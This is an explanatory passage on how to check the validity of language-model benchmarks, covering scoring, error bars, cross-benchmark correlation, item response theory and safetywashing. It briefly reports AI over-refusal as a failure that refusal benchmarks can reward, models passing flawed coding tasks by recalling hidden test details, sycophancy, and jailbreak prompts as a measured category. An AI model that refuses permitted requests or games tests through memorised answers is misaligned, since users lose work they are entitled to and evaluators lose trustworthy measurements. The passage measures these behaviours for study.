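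Items that share a source need extra care because a model that solves one version of a problem will probably solve the others, so ten versions add little information. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this with templates made from GSM8K problems. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from only 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points.

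The usual error bars don't show this. In the 10-template draws, they stayed about as wide as before, and nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. So although templates are a good defense against leaks, the team needs many of them. Roig's benchmark has 570 items from 19 templates, and its error bars come from repeated runs on those templates, so they don't show how much the scores would have changed with a different 19.

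A small sample can still serve a narrow purpose. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) picked 100 items from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and used them to estimate models' scores on the whole test to within 2 points on average. The method selects items whose results predict the results on others, and it can fail for a model that specializes in one field. It also estimates only the MMLU score, so any faults in MMLU affect the estimate too.

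### The form of the answer

Multiple-choice questions, which 40.0% of the benchmarks used at least in part, are quick to mark. But they let models guess or eliminate wrong options, and a doctor seldom gives an assistant four options. Free responses are closer to real use but harder to mark. A further 21.1% of the benchmarks required a structured format such as JSON, which software can read easily.

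Any answer format requires skills of its own. A model might remember the patient's allergy perfectly but leave out a bracket, and a strict scoring program would give it no credit. The score then partly measures formatting, and it may penalize weaker models most. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the format separately or allowing retries. Roig's benchmark does something similar by repeating its easiest database task three times, each time with different formatting instructions. A model that succeeds on the original but fails the repeats has trouble with formatting rather than with databases.

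Background knowledge causes the same problem. Suppose a patient mentions taking warfarin and twenty messages later asks whether aspirin is safe. A model may answer badly because it fails to use the earlier message, or because it lacks the background knowledge that taking the two drugs together can cause bleeding. Bean and colleagues recommend testing for the relevant facts first and adjusting the score. But if the team drops the items that depend on facts a model got wrong, each model takes a different test. Where possible, it is simpler to state the fact in the question for every model.

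The extra skill in GSM8K is arithmetic. Bean and colleagues propose letting a model answer with an expression, such as 48 + 48/2 for Natalia's clips, and having the scoring software calculate the result. This would give every model the same help, whereas some laboratories may provide a calculator in their tests and others may not.

Whether a skill is unwanted in a test depends on the claim the test is meant to support. If the hospital's record system accepts only JSON, a model that can't produce JSON is no use there, and the team should count those failures. The team should still report them separately, because an engineer can fix a missing bracket far more easily than an omitted allergy, and because changing the format can change how the models rank.

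### Marking the answers

Exact match is by far the most common metric, used at least in part by 81.3% of the benchmarks and alone by 40.7%. It takes few resources, and anyone can repeat it and get the same result. It works well when there is one right answer that a model can write in only one way, but it would reject nearly every good summary of a patient's history. The alternatives are partial credit (20.9%), scoring by an AI model, called a model judge (17.1%), and human ratings (13.0%). Model judges can apply criteria that a community has written.

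A code benchmark can run a program and test what it does, so any correct solution should pass, but the tasks themselves can be flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks from a version of SWE-bench that experts had already cleaned up. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82. That is 16% of the full set of 500, most of which OpenAI did not audit.

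The most common flaw was that tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests loaded a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the instructions, so a correct solution with any other name would fail. In other tasks, the tests covered problems missing from the instructions.

Flaws like these reward models that have seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone. In its written reasoning for one task, the model recalled a detail from the software's later release notes that the hidden tests required. Every model OpenAI probed could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks.

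*Relic* (2026) sensibly proposes that a benchmark may hide its test cases but not its requirements. If the instructions ask for software that reads JSON and CSV files, the hidden tests can fairly include a new and unusual JSON file but not a YAML file, because nobody told the model to support YAML.

OpenAI told developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the advice five months later, on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. A second audit had led OpenAI to estimate that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken. The best score by then was 80.3%, so if the estimate is right, the top model must have passed broken tasks making up at least about a tenth of the benchmark. Some tests accepted incomplete work; in other cases the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement missing from the task. *SWE-Bench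 Pro V2* (2026) has since repaired some tasks and discarded others, leaving 642.

Reading the answers can reveal faults like these. Bean and colleagues recommend an error analysis to see whether models fail because they lack the ability being tested or for some unrelated reason. The team should also read a sample of the successes. An audit of failures alone, like OpenAI's first one, will find tests that are too strict but is likely to miss those that are too lenient.

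### Whether one model beat another

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose the hospital's team has 200 items, and model A gets 84% right while model B gets 80%. A leads by 4 points, or eight items. If the team treats the two results as independent samples, the standard errors are

SE(A) = √(0.84 × 0.16 / 200) ≈ 2.6 points

SE(B) = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) ≈ 2.8 points

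SE(A − B) = √(2.6² + 2.8²) ≈ 3.8 points.

The 95% interval for the difference is 4 ± 1.96 × 3.8, or about −3.5 to 11.5 points, so B could still be the better model.

This calculation throws away useful information, because both models answered the same items. Most items are probably easy for both or hard for both, and these reveal nothing about which model is better. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends comparing the models item by item. Let b be the number of items that only A got right and c the number that only B got right. Here b − c = 8, and with n items the standard error of the difference is

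SE = √{[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n}.

The fewer items the models disagree on, the smaller this becomes, as three invented cases show:

| Only A right | Only B right | Standard error | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 25 | 3.8 points | −3.4 to 11.4 |
| 14 | 6 | 2.2 points | −0.3 to 8.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.7 points | 0.7 to 7.3 |

In the top row, the models disagree about as often as they would if their successes were unrelated, so pairing gains nothing. In the bottom row, A is right on 10 of the 12 items where they disagree, which is reasonable evidence that it is better. The scores are 84% and 80% in every row, so a reader who sees only the scores can't tell which case applies. Benchmark makers should therefore publish results for each item.

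If they haven't, they can use a rule of thumb. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's own score. That would be about 2.7 points here, so a typical 4-point lead on 200 items could still be luck. Using Wang's rule in Miller's sample-size formula, the team would need roughly 720 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point difference.

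Evaluators can also have each model answer every item several times and average the results, since a model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. For two models that score around 50% on HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang calculates that a difference must reach 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing (comparing the models item by item) and 8 points with it. With both pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough. Averaging reduces the random variation between attempts but not the variation due to which items are in the test.

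The usual formula for standard error is unreliable on very small benchmarks. If a model answers all 20 of 20 items correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model's true accuracy is known exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead. Both give a range of about 84% to 100% for this model's true accuracy.

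The formulas also assume that the items are independent. If the team wrote ten questions about each of 20 patients, the set is equivalent to closer to 20 independent items than 200. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) handles shared sources and item-by-item comparison.

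When a model judge marks the answers, the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions add further error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that standard errors that ignored these choices were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been. Adding items won't reduce this error, so the team should also mark a sample of the answers with different judges and instructions.

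## Checking whether benchmarks measure what they are named for

The hospital team's test may have sound items and sensible error bars and still measure the wrong thing. The models with high scores may write in a style the model judge prefers without remembering a patient's history any better than the others. The team can investigate this by running the same models on other tests. If the test measures memory, its scores should agree closely with scores on other memory tests and less closely with scores on tests of, say, politeness.

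### Separating the concept from the format

Two tests can agree because they measure the same concept or because they have the same format, and a single correlation can't show which. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed a table that helps separate these explanations. A researcher measures several concepts ("traits"), each by several methods, and the table lists the correlation between every pair of tests.

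Suppose a laboratory tests a few dozen models for reasoning and for fairness. It tests each concept once with multiple-choice questions and once with written answers that a model judge marks. These results are invented:

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Fairness, multiple choice | Reasoning, written | Fairness, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Fairness, multiple choice | 0.70 | (0.88) | | |
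| Reasoning, written | 0.35 | 0.20 | (0.86) | |
| Fairness, written | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.65 | (0.85) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which measure how consistent each test is with itself. They are all high, so random error is not the problem.

The two reasoning tests correlate at only 0.35 and the two fairness tests at 0.30, though each pair would agree closely if the tests measured what their names suggest. The two multiple-choice tests correlate at 0.70 and the two written tests at 0.65, even though each of these pairs combines a reasoning test with a fairness test. The scores therefore depend more on a test's format than on the concept it is named for. Most of the differences between models probably come from skill at eliminating wrong options, or at writing answers the judge likes. A researcher who had only the multiple-choice results might have concluded that models that reason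 well are also fair.

If the tests are valid, tests of the same concept should agree strongly even when their formats differ. They should also agree more than tests of different concepts do, even when those share a format.

### Comparing 56 benchmarks

Nobody designs AI benchmarks as a matched set like this. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues adapted the method to 56 existing benchmarks and ran 53 models on them. Seventeen of the benchmarks concern capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization). The other 39 concern safety, which they divided into refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behavior and bias.

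A psychologist with a new anxiety test would normally compare it with an already validated one. Few if any AI benchmarks have been validated, so Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by concept, based on what their makers said they measured. They then checked whether benchmarks in the same group agreed with one another more than with the rest.

They compared how the benchmarks ranked the models, because 70% on an easy test may be worth less than 40% on a hard one. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation. For n models with no ties, it is

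ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two benchmarks. If five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on one benchmark and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on another, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, exactly opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

The researchers dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings were unreliable. On four, the best model led the median one by less than 5% of the possible range, a gap too small to rank the models reliably. On the other four, three models ranked differently than in HELM, the large 2022 evaluation project, apparently because the models had trouble with the answer format. One of these was bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions. The instructions called for a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions required a two-word route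 such as "west north". A model that followed the instructions and answered "west" got no credit, and 47 of the models scored zero on all 52.

This left 48 benchmarks, of which 37 had items that a model gets either right or wrong. Desai and colleagues used those 37 for a second analysis.

### One latent trait or two

That analysis uses *item response theory*, a set of statistical models from educational testing. These models treat each answer as the result of the item's difficulty and the test-taker's latent trait, an unobserved quantity inferred from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, which has one parameter for each item, the probability that model m gets item i right is

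P(Yₘᵢ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₘ − bᵢ))),

where θₘ is the model's latent trait and bᵢ is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. When θ is 2 units above b, the chance is 88%, and when it is 2 units below, 12%.

For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted this equation in two ways: a shared version, in which each model has a single θ for both benchmarks, and a separate version, in which it has one θ for each. They hid 20% of the answers, fitted both versions to the rest, and used them to predict the hidden ones. Testing on hidden answers matters because the separate version has more numbers to adjust, so it would fit the visible answers better even if the extra numbers meant nothing.

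They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The result for each pair of benchmarks is

ΔAUC = AUC(separate) − AUC(shared).

A value near zero means one latent trait predicts the answers about as well as two, so the analysis gives no reason to think the benchmarks measure different things. A larger value means a model's success on one benchmark predicts its success on the other less well.

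The equation assumes that every item separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* on eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 models, and the data contradicted it on all eight. They replaced θₘ − bᵢ with aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ), where aᵢ is the item's sharpness, and a varied about tenfold within each benchmark. Separate θs can therefore improve the predictions merely because one benchmark's items are sharper than the other's, so a small positive ΔAUC is weak evidence that the benchmarks measure two different traits.

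Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) raise a more general concern in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* Psychologists developed these methods for human testing, where thousands of people might take a fairly short test, whereas AI researchers typically have a few dozen models and thousands of items. Desai and colleagues accept that the equation doesn't suit every benchmark, and they treat a poor fit as a reason to examine a benchmark more closely, not as proof that it is invalid.

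### Benchmarks with the same label

Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed fairly consistently, but safety benchmarks often did not. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety. Many pairs of benchmarks for refusal, safety detection and bias had correlations near or below zero. The item-level results were similar, with an average ΔAUC of 0.012 for capability benchmarks with the same label and 0.032 for safety benchmarks. The least biased model on one bias benchmark might well not be the least biased on another.

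Part of the weak agreement between benchmarks with the same label comes from how broad the labels are. DiscrimEval, a bias benchmark, checks whether a model's decisions about such things as loans and organ transplants vary with a person's age, gender or race. Another bias benchmark rewards a model for treating groups differently when the situation calls for it. Both are reasonable things to want from a model, but there is no obvious reason the two benchmarks should rank models the same way. Desai and colleagues say the labels are often fairly high-level because benchmark makers vary so much in how precisely they describe their concepts.

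The capability benchmarks have the opposite problem. Except for summarization, which was distinct from the rest, two capability benchmarks with different labels correlated as strongly on average as two with the same label. The average ΔAUC was 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, 0.002 for two knowledge benchmarks, and 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark. So a single latent trait fit the mixed pairs slightly better than it fit pairs of reasoning benchmarks.

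Two measures of the same ability should correlate more strongly than measures of different abilities, and here they didn't. Reasoning and knowledge may still be different abilities, since related abilities can correlate, as they do in Freiesleben's network. But when a company reports high "reasoning" and "knowledge" scores, the two scores may largely measure the same thing.

### Agreement that comes from the design

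Desai and colleagues looked for the pattern from the invented table in two places, starting with the bias benchmarks. BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, and the fairness test in DecodingTrust, a collection of trustworthiness tests, both give separate scores for gender and race. If both measured gender bias, BBQ's gender score should correlate more strongly with DecodingTrust's gender score than with BBQ's race score. Across the bias benchmarks, the researchers found the reverse. The average correlation between scores for different groups on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than between scores for the same group on different benchmarks.

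The results of a bias benchmark depend heavily on its design, which includes its makers' definition of bias as well as its format. BBQ tests for stereotypes in answers to questions, while DecodingTrust's fairness test uses predictions of income, so they might give conflicting results even if both used the same kind of question.

Desai and colleagues then compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, in three formats: multiple choice, free answers scored by exact match, and free answers scored by a model judge. They used a regression to estimate how much a shared concept and a shared format each contributed to the correlation between two benchmarks. In outline, it was

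correlation = constant + β₁ × (same concept) + β₂ × (same format).

The coefficient was 0.138 for concept and 0.275 for format, so format predicted agreement about twice as strongly. Dividing the formats only into model judges and everything else raised the coefficient for format to 0.526 and lowered the one for concept to −0.058, so concept no longer had an effect in the expected direction.

These figures are less conclusive than they look because format and concept overlap heavily in this set. All the benchmarks that use a model judge test refusal, and the multiple-choice part of SGBench is the only refusal benchmark that doesn't use one. It ranked the models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks did than like the other refusal benchmarks did, as one would expect if format mattered most, but it is only one benchmark. A full Campbell–Fiske design would also need reasoning tests with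 a model judge and several more refusal tests without one.

The results of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also suggest that the way benchmarks are scored can affect how their results correlate. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain a set of correlations, and found three factors in their eight benchmarks. One factor, which they named "contextual harm", consists of AdvBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, a health benchmark. Another refusal benchmark, HarmBench, belongs mainly to a different factor. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight that score answers by searching for particular strings of text, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their names for the factors only summarize the statistical patterns.

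### A bias benchmark that tracks reasoning

BBQ is probably the most important case, since AI companies often use it to report on bias. Of the commercial releases that Desai and colleagues checked, BBQ accuracy was the only bias result for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6.

To test whether BBQ accuracy measures bias, Desai and colleagues took its average correlation with the reasoning benchmarks, ignoring sign, and subtracted its average correlation with the other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy tracks reasoning more closely than bias. The same test supported the label of OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-refusal. Its differences were between −0.62 and −0.52 for the three capabilities they tried, so it fitted its own label far better than any of them. However, the other bias benchmarks correlate so weakly with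 one another that even a good bias benchmark might not correlate with them much, which makes BBQ's result harder to interpret.

One of their examples helps explain the result. The model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and has to say who is strong by choosing "John", "Maria" or "Not answerable". The right answer is "Not answerable", because going to the gym together doesn't show who is strong. A model that associates strength with men might choose "John", but so might a model with no such association that fails to notice the information is missing. Both would be marked wrong, so accuracy can't distinguish prejudice from poor reasoning.

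BBQ's makers anticipated this problem. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *BBQ*, built 58,492 questions from 325 templates and paired each question with its opposite. Here the opposite would be who is weak. A model that answers "John" to the first question and "Maria" to the second has followed the stereotype twice, while one that answers "John" both times has followed it once and gone against it once. Parrish and colleagues therefore calculate

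s = 2 × (answers that fit the stereotype / answers that name a person) − 1,

and for ambiguous questions like this one they multiply s by 1 − accuracy, so that a model with more wrong answers gets a more extreme bias score.

Suppose two models each correctly answer "Not answerable" to 60 of 100 ambiguous questions, so both are 60% accurate. If 30 of the first model's other 40 answers fit the stereotype, s is 0.5 and its bias score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If only 20 of the second model's other 40 answers fit it, its bias score is 0. Parrish and colleagues found a similar difference within one model, UnifiedQA. On ambiguous questions it was equally accurate about religion and nationality, but its errors about religion followed stereotypes much more often.

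BBQ also has a version of each question with enough information to answer it. These versions test whether a stereotype can override a stated fact. Overall accuracy on them mostly measures reading comprehension, so the more useful measure is the gap in accuracy between questions where the stated fact fits the stereotype and questions where it contradicts it. In 2021 that gap averaged up to 3.4 percentage points.

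This may explain much of the link with reasoning, because Desai and colleagues used BBQ accuracy averaged over both versions. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that scores on the questions with enough information had a correlation of 0.77 with general capability, while scores on the ambiguous ones had a correlation of −0.37. A company reporting on bias should therefore give the bias score for the ambiguous questions, not overall accuracy. Even then, as Parrish and colleagues warn, a score near zero doesn't prove that a model is unbiased, because BBQ covers only certain stereotypes, all from English-speaking American culture.

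DecodingTrust's fairness test gives a model facts about a person, including race, gender, age and education, and has it predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The score is the difference between groups in how often the model predicts a high income. Desai and colleagues found that this score tracks knowledge more closely than bias, by 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24), and that more knowledgeable models tend to look less fair. They suggest that these models know more about real income inequalities and use that knowledge in their predictions.

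This correlation is weaker evidence against the benchmark than the BBQ result. If a knowledgeable model uses race to guess people's incomes, the test has correctly detected something that many people would call unfair and that a bank would want to know about. The unfairness would still be real even if, as the correlation suggests, knowledge contributes to it.

### Refusal and over-refusal

Some safety benchmarks separate clearly. Refusal benchmarks consist of harmful requests that a model should decline. A model that declined everything would get a perfect score, so researchers later created over-refusal benchmarks, whose requests only look harmful. Desai and colleagues scored both so that higher was better and found an average correlation of −0.42 between the two types. The average ΔAUC was 0.021 for pairs of refusal benchmarks, 0.010 for pairs of over-refusal benchmarks and 0.062 for pairs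 with one of each, the highest for any pairing of concepts.

But a single latent trait could also explain these results. A tendency to refuse would raise scores on refusal benchmarks and lower them on over-refusal benchmarks, and the shared version of the equation cannot represent a trait with opposite effects. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a method that can, and they also concluded that a single trait could explain the scores. In their results, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, both refusal benchmarks, correlated at 0.89 with each other and at between −0.67 and −0.77 with a difficult version of OR-Bench. They treat all three as measures of "refusal strictness", with OR-Bench at the opposite end of the scale.

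Under either interpretation, averaging the benchmarks is a bad idea. A model that refused every request would score 100% on refusal and 0% on over-refusal, so it would average 83% on a suite with five refusal benchmarks and one over-refusal benchmark, even though it would be almost useless. Evaluators should report the two scores separately, especially as the correlation of −0.42 is far enough from −1 that a model could do well on both.

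### Safety scores that rise with capability

The finding about BBQ extends earlier work by Ren and colleagues, who asked how much safety benchmarks actually measure general capability. They reduced the scores of several dozen models on 12 capability benchmarks, including GSM8K, to a single capability score for each model. This score was the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varied most across models, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability scores and scores on each safety benchmark, after adjusting the safety scores so that higher always meant safer.

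| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| DiscrimEval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
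| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the average correlation between capability benchmarks was 0.68. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A developer could improve scores on these benchmarks just by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, a practice they call "safetywashing".

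The choice of metric alone can make a benchmark measure something other than what it is named for. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Ren and colleagues measured calibration on the same questions with two metrics. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be correct, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. Root-mean-square calibration error, which compares stated confidence with the share of answers that were right, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so comparing models by their Brier scores mostly shows which is more accurate.

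A benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still be valid. Recognizing a moral problem takes understanding, so more capable models may really be better at it. If so, their ETHICS scores should be higher, but a higher score wouldn't be evidence that the developer did anything for safety beyond making the model more capable, or that the model will act on what it recognizes. A low correlation isn't enough to show that a benchmark is valid, because scores from a random number generator would also be unrelated to capability.

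Desai and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect with newer models and more benchmarks. The benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts, but the average difference was only 0.04. A single latent trait fit an ethics benchmark paired with a capability benchmark as well as it fit two capability benchmarks (ΔAUC of 0.012 in both cases).

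They counted a refusal on WMDP as a wrong answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions. A low score can therefore mean either that a model lacks dangerous knowledge or that it has the knowledge but refuses to answer. The difference matters if someone later finds a way around the refusals.

### Many-sided concepts and general ability

Desai and colleagues don't take weak agreement among safety benchmarks as proof that the benchmarks are bad. Bias may be a composed concept, made up of several aspects, like newborn health in the Apgar score. Two sound benchmarks could then disagree because they measure different aspects. Benchmark makers have to say which aspect they mean to measure, and only benchmarks of the same aspect should be expected to agree.

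Nor did they remove the effect of general ability, which may drive scores on many benchmarks at once. If r is the correlation between two benchmarks, and g₁ and g₂ are their correlations with a general ability score, the correlation that remains after allowing for general ability is

(r − g₁g₂) / √[(1 − g₁²)(1 − g₂²)].

Desai and colleagues found that reasoning and knowledge are hard to tell apart, but so far this finding applies only to scores that haven't been corrected for general ability. They suggest a correction of this kind for future work. Suppose a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark correlate at 0.72 with each other and at 0.85 with general ability. After controlling for general ability, the correlation between them is about −0.01, so general ability would explain all of their agreement. If two reasoning benchmarks still agreed after the same correction, reasoning and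 knowledge would be distinguishable.

Their results don't seem to depend on old models. When they split the models into those released before October 2024 and those released later, eight of their nine main results held in both halves. The ninth, on OR-Bench, was in the same direction but too uncertain with half as many models. The difference in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was larger among the newer models, at 0.38 compared with 0.21 among the older ones.

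The full study took about 1,050 hours of computing on H200 chips, but a benchmark maker can do a smaller version with less computing because Desai and colleagues have published their models' answers and scores. The hospital's team could run its memory test on 20 or 30 of the same models and compare the rankings. It would also need a second memory test in a different format, such as multiple choice, and a test that uses the same model judge to score something other than memory. If the hospital's test agreed more closely with the non-memory test than with the second memory test, the team should suspect the judge before drawing any conclusions about memory.

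## Checking whether scores predict performance elsewhere

Even if the hospital's memory test gives similar results to other memory tests, the manager doesn't know whether a model will remember an allergy in real use. The tests may all share a fault, such as using invented patients who describe their history in neat sentences, or they may mostly reflect general ability.

To check the test's predictive validity, the team could rank ten models by their memory scores, then have clinicians count how often each model overlooks something in real conversations. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of validity that such a comparison can establish. A benchmark has *criterion validity* if differences in models' scores match differences in a relevant outside result, and *incremental validity* if it also adds information that a measure of general capability lacks. If more capable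 models both score higher on memory and overlook fewer allergies, the memory test would predict the oversights, but a math test might predict them just as well.

Benchmark scores can be checked against results close to the test or far from it. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) calls predicting results on held-out items from the same benchmark the weakest check, because passing it shows little, although failing it is a serious problem. Predicting scores on a different benchmark is harder, and predicting what happens when people use the model is harder still.

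### General ability and model size

To predict one benchmark from others, researchers usually condense many scores into a few underlying abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compares two ways to do this and proposes a third that combines them.

Social scientists use latent factor models, which treat each score as a weighted sum of a few latent traits, plus an error:

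score on benchmark i = Lᵢ₁f₁ + Lᵢ₂f₂ + … + eᵢ.

Here f₁ and f₂ are a model's levels of two traits, and the loadings Lᵢ₁ and Lᵢ₂ measure how strongly the score on benchmark i depends on each. The error eᵢ covers whatever is specific to that benchmark, such as confusing instructions.

When researchers fit these equations to language models, one factor tends to dominate. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac could not acceptably fit factors from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, Freiesleben's recommended starting point, to the scores of 591 models. But they found one factor that influenced every test and accounted for about 66% of the variance, and they called it "artificial general ability", after the general factor in human intelligence.

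Kearns suspects that this factor mostly reflects model size. A language model has a known number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and models with more of them usually score higher. People have no equivalent, so the psychologists' equations leave size out.

Computer scientists' scaling laws predict a model's score from its size, measured in parameters or training computation, usually along an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of guessing. A later version, called observational scaling laws, replaces size with a few summary numbers calculated from the model's scores on other benchmarks. That calculation has no error term, so if a benchmark has a confusing answer format, the format's effect on scores is counted as part of the models' estimated capabilities.

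Kearns's *structured capabilities model* includes both size and error. In outline, it has two steps:

fₖ = wₖ log(n) + uₖ

tᵢ = Lᵢ₁f₁ + Lᵢ₂f₂ + … + eᵢ.

The first equation says that each ability fₖ depends on the number of parameters n, plus a part uₖ that size doesn't explain. The second is the latent factor model again, with a transformed score tᵢ in place of the raw one. Apart from constants that shift and stretch it, the transformation is

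t = log[(s − c) / (1 − s)],

where s is the raw score and c is the score expected from guessing. This straightens the S-shaped curve. With four options per question, c is 0.25, and a rise from 90% to 95% counts almost three times as much as a rise from 60% to 65%.

Kearns fitted the structured model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open language models. The data covered 4,395 models and 19 multiple-choice tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, such as counting objects, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. An ordinary latent factor model produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared and rose with model size. The structured model instead produced three sizable factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first appears in fairly small models and matters most for simple tasks such as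 counting, while the third appears mainly in the largest models and matters for tasks with many steps.

The results don't quite support Kearns's conclusion that the general factor was an illusion created by size. A version with transformed scores and no information about size produced almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation apparently broke up the dominant factor. Removing the effect of size from the scores only lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Size explains some of the agreement, but among models of similar size, those that do well on one task still tend to do well on the others.

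Kearns then tested prediction by withholding one task at a time. For each withheld task, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18 tasks, used the lower-scoring 80% of models to fit the relationship between those abilities and the withheld task, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error, on the transformed scale, was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone.

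The difference between the first two is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single task. The structured model's advantage over size is much more convincing, because it did better on all 19 tasks. Results on other tests therefore contain useful information that a parameter count doesn't. But all 19 tasks come from one benchmark and have the same format, so this is still a fairly easy kind of prediction.

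### Whether economic benchmarks measure something separate

Companies choosing a model for office work may look at "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks that use software tools. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asked whether these measure anything that other benchmarks don't. Zhu used data from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard on July 6, 2026, covering 421 model configurations (each a model at one effort setting) and 12 benchmarks. Four were economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench and two tests from the τ-Bench family. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

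Zhu tested how many factors the scores support by comparing the variation each factor explains with what factors in random data of the same size would explain. The first factor scored 9.53, above its threshold of 1.79, but the second scored 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. The scores therefore support one factor, with no separate factor for economic work. Companies now seldom publish parameter counts for their leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead and still found only one factor.

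The predictive test withheld each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance in the withheld ones. Three factors explained 81%, a larger improvement than chance alone would produce. Three factors therefore predict better than a single number, although one factor was enough in the structural test.

Zhu's explanation is that a second factor has to be large for the structural test to detect it, especially with only 96 rows of data, whereas a small amount of extra information can improve a prediction.

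The predictive result also depends on the prediction method. It held for linear methods, which fitted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees. It also isn't evidence of a distinct economic ability, because the three factors improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks slightly more than those of the economic ones. When Zhu predicted GDPval, the predictors still included the other three economic benchmarks. Withholding all four at once would have better tested whether they have something special in common, but Zhu did not do this.

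Someone choosing a model can reasonably use the overall index to make a shortlist, then check the benchmark closest to the intended work. Comparing models released at about the same time also helps, because the main factor rises with release date, so a ranking that mixes old and new models partly sorts them by age.

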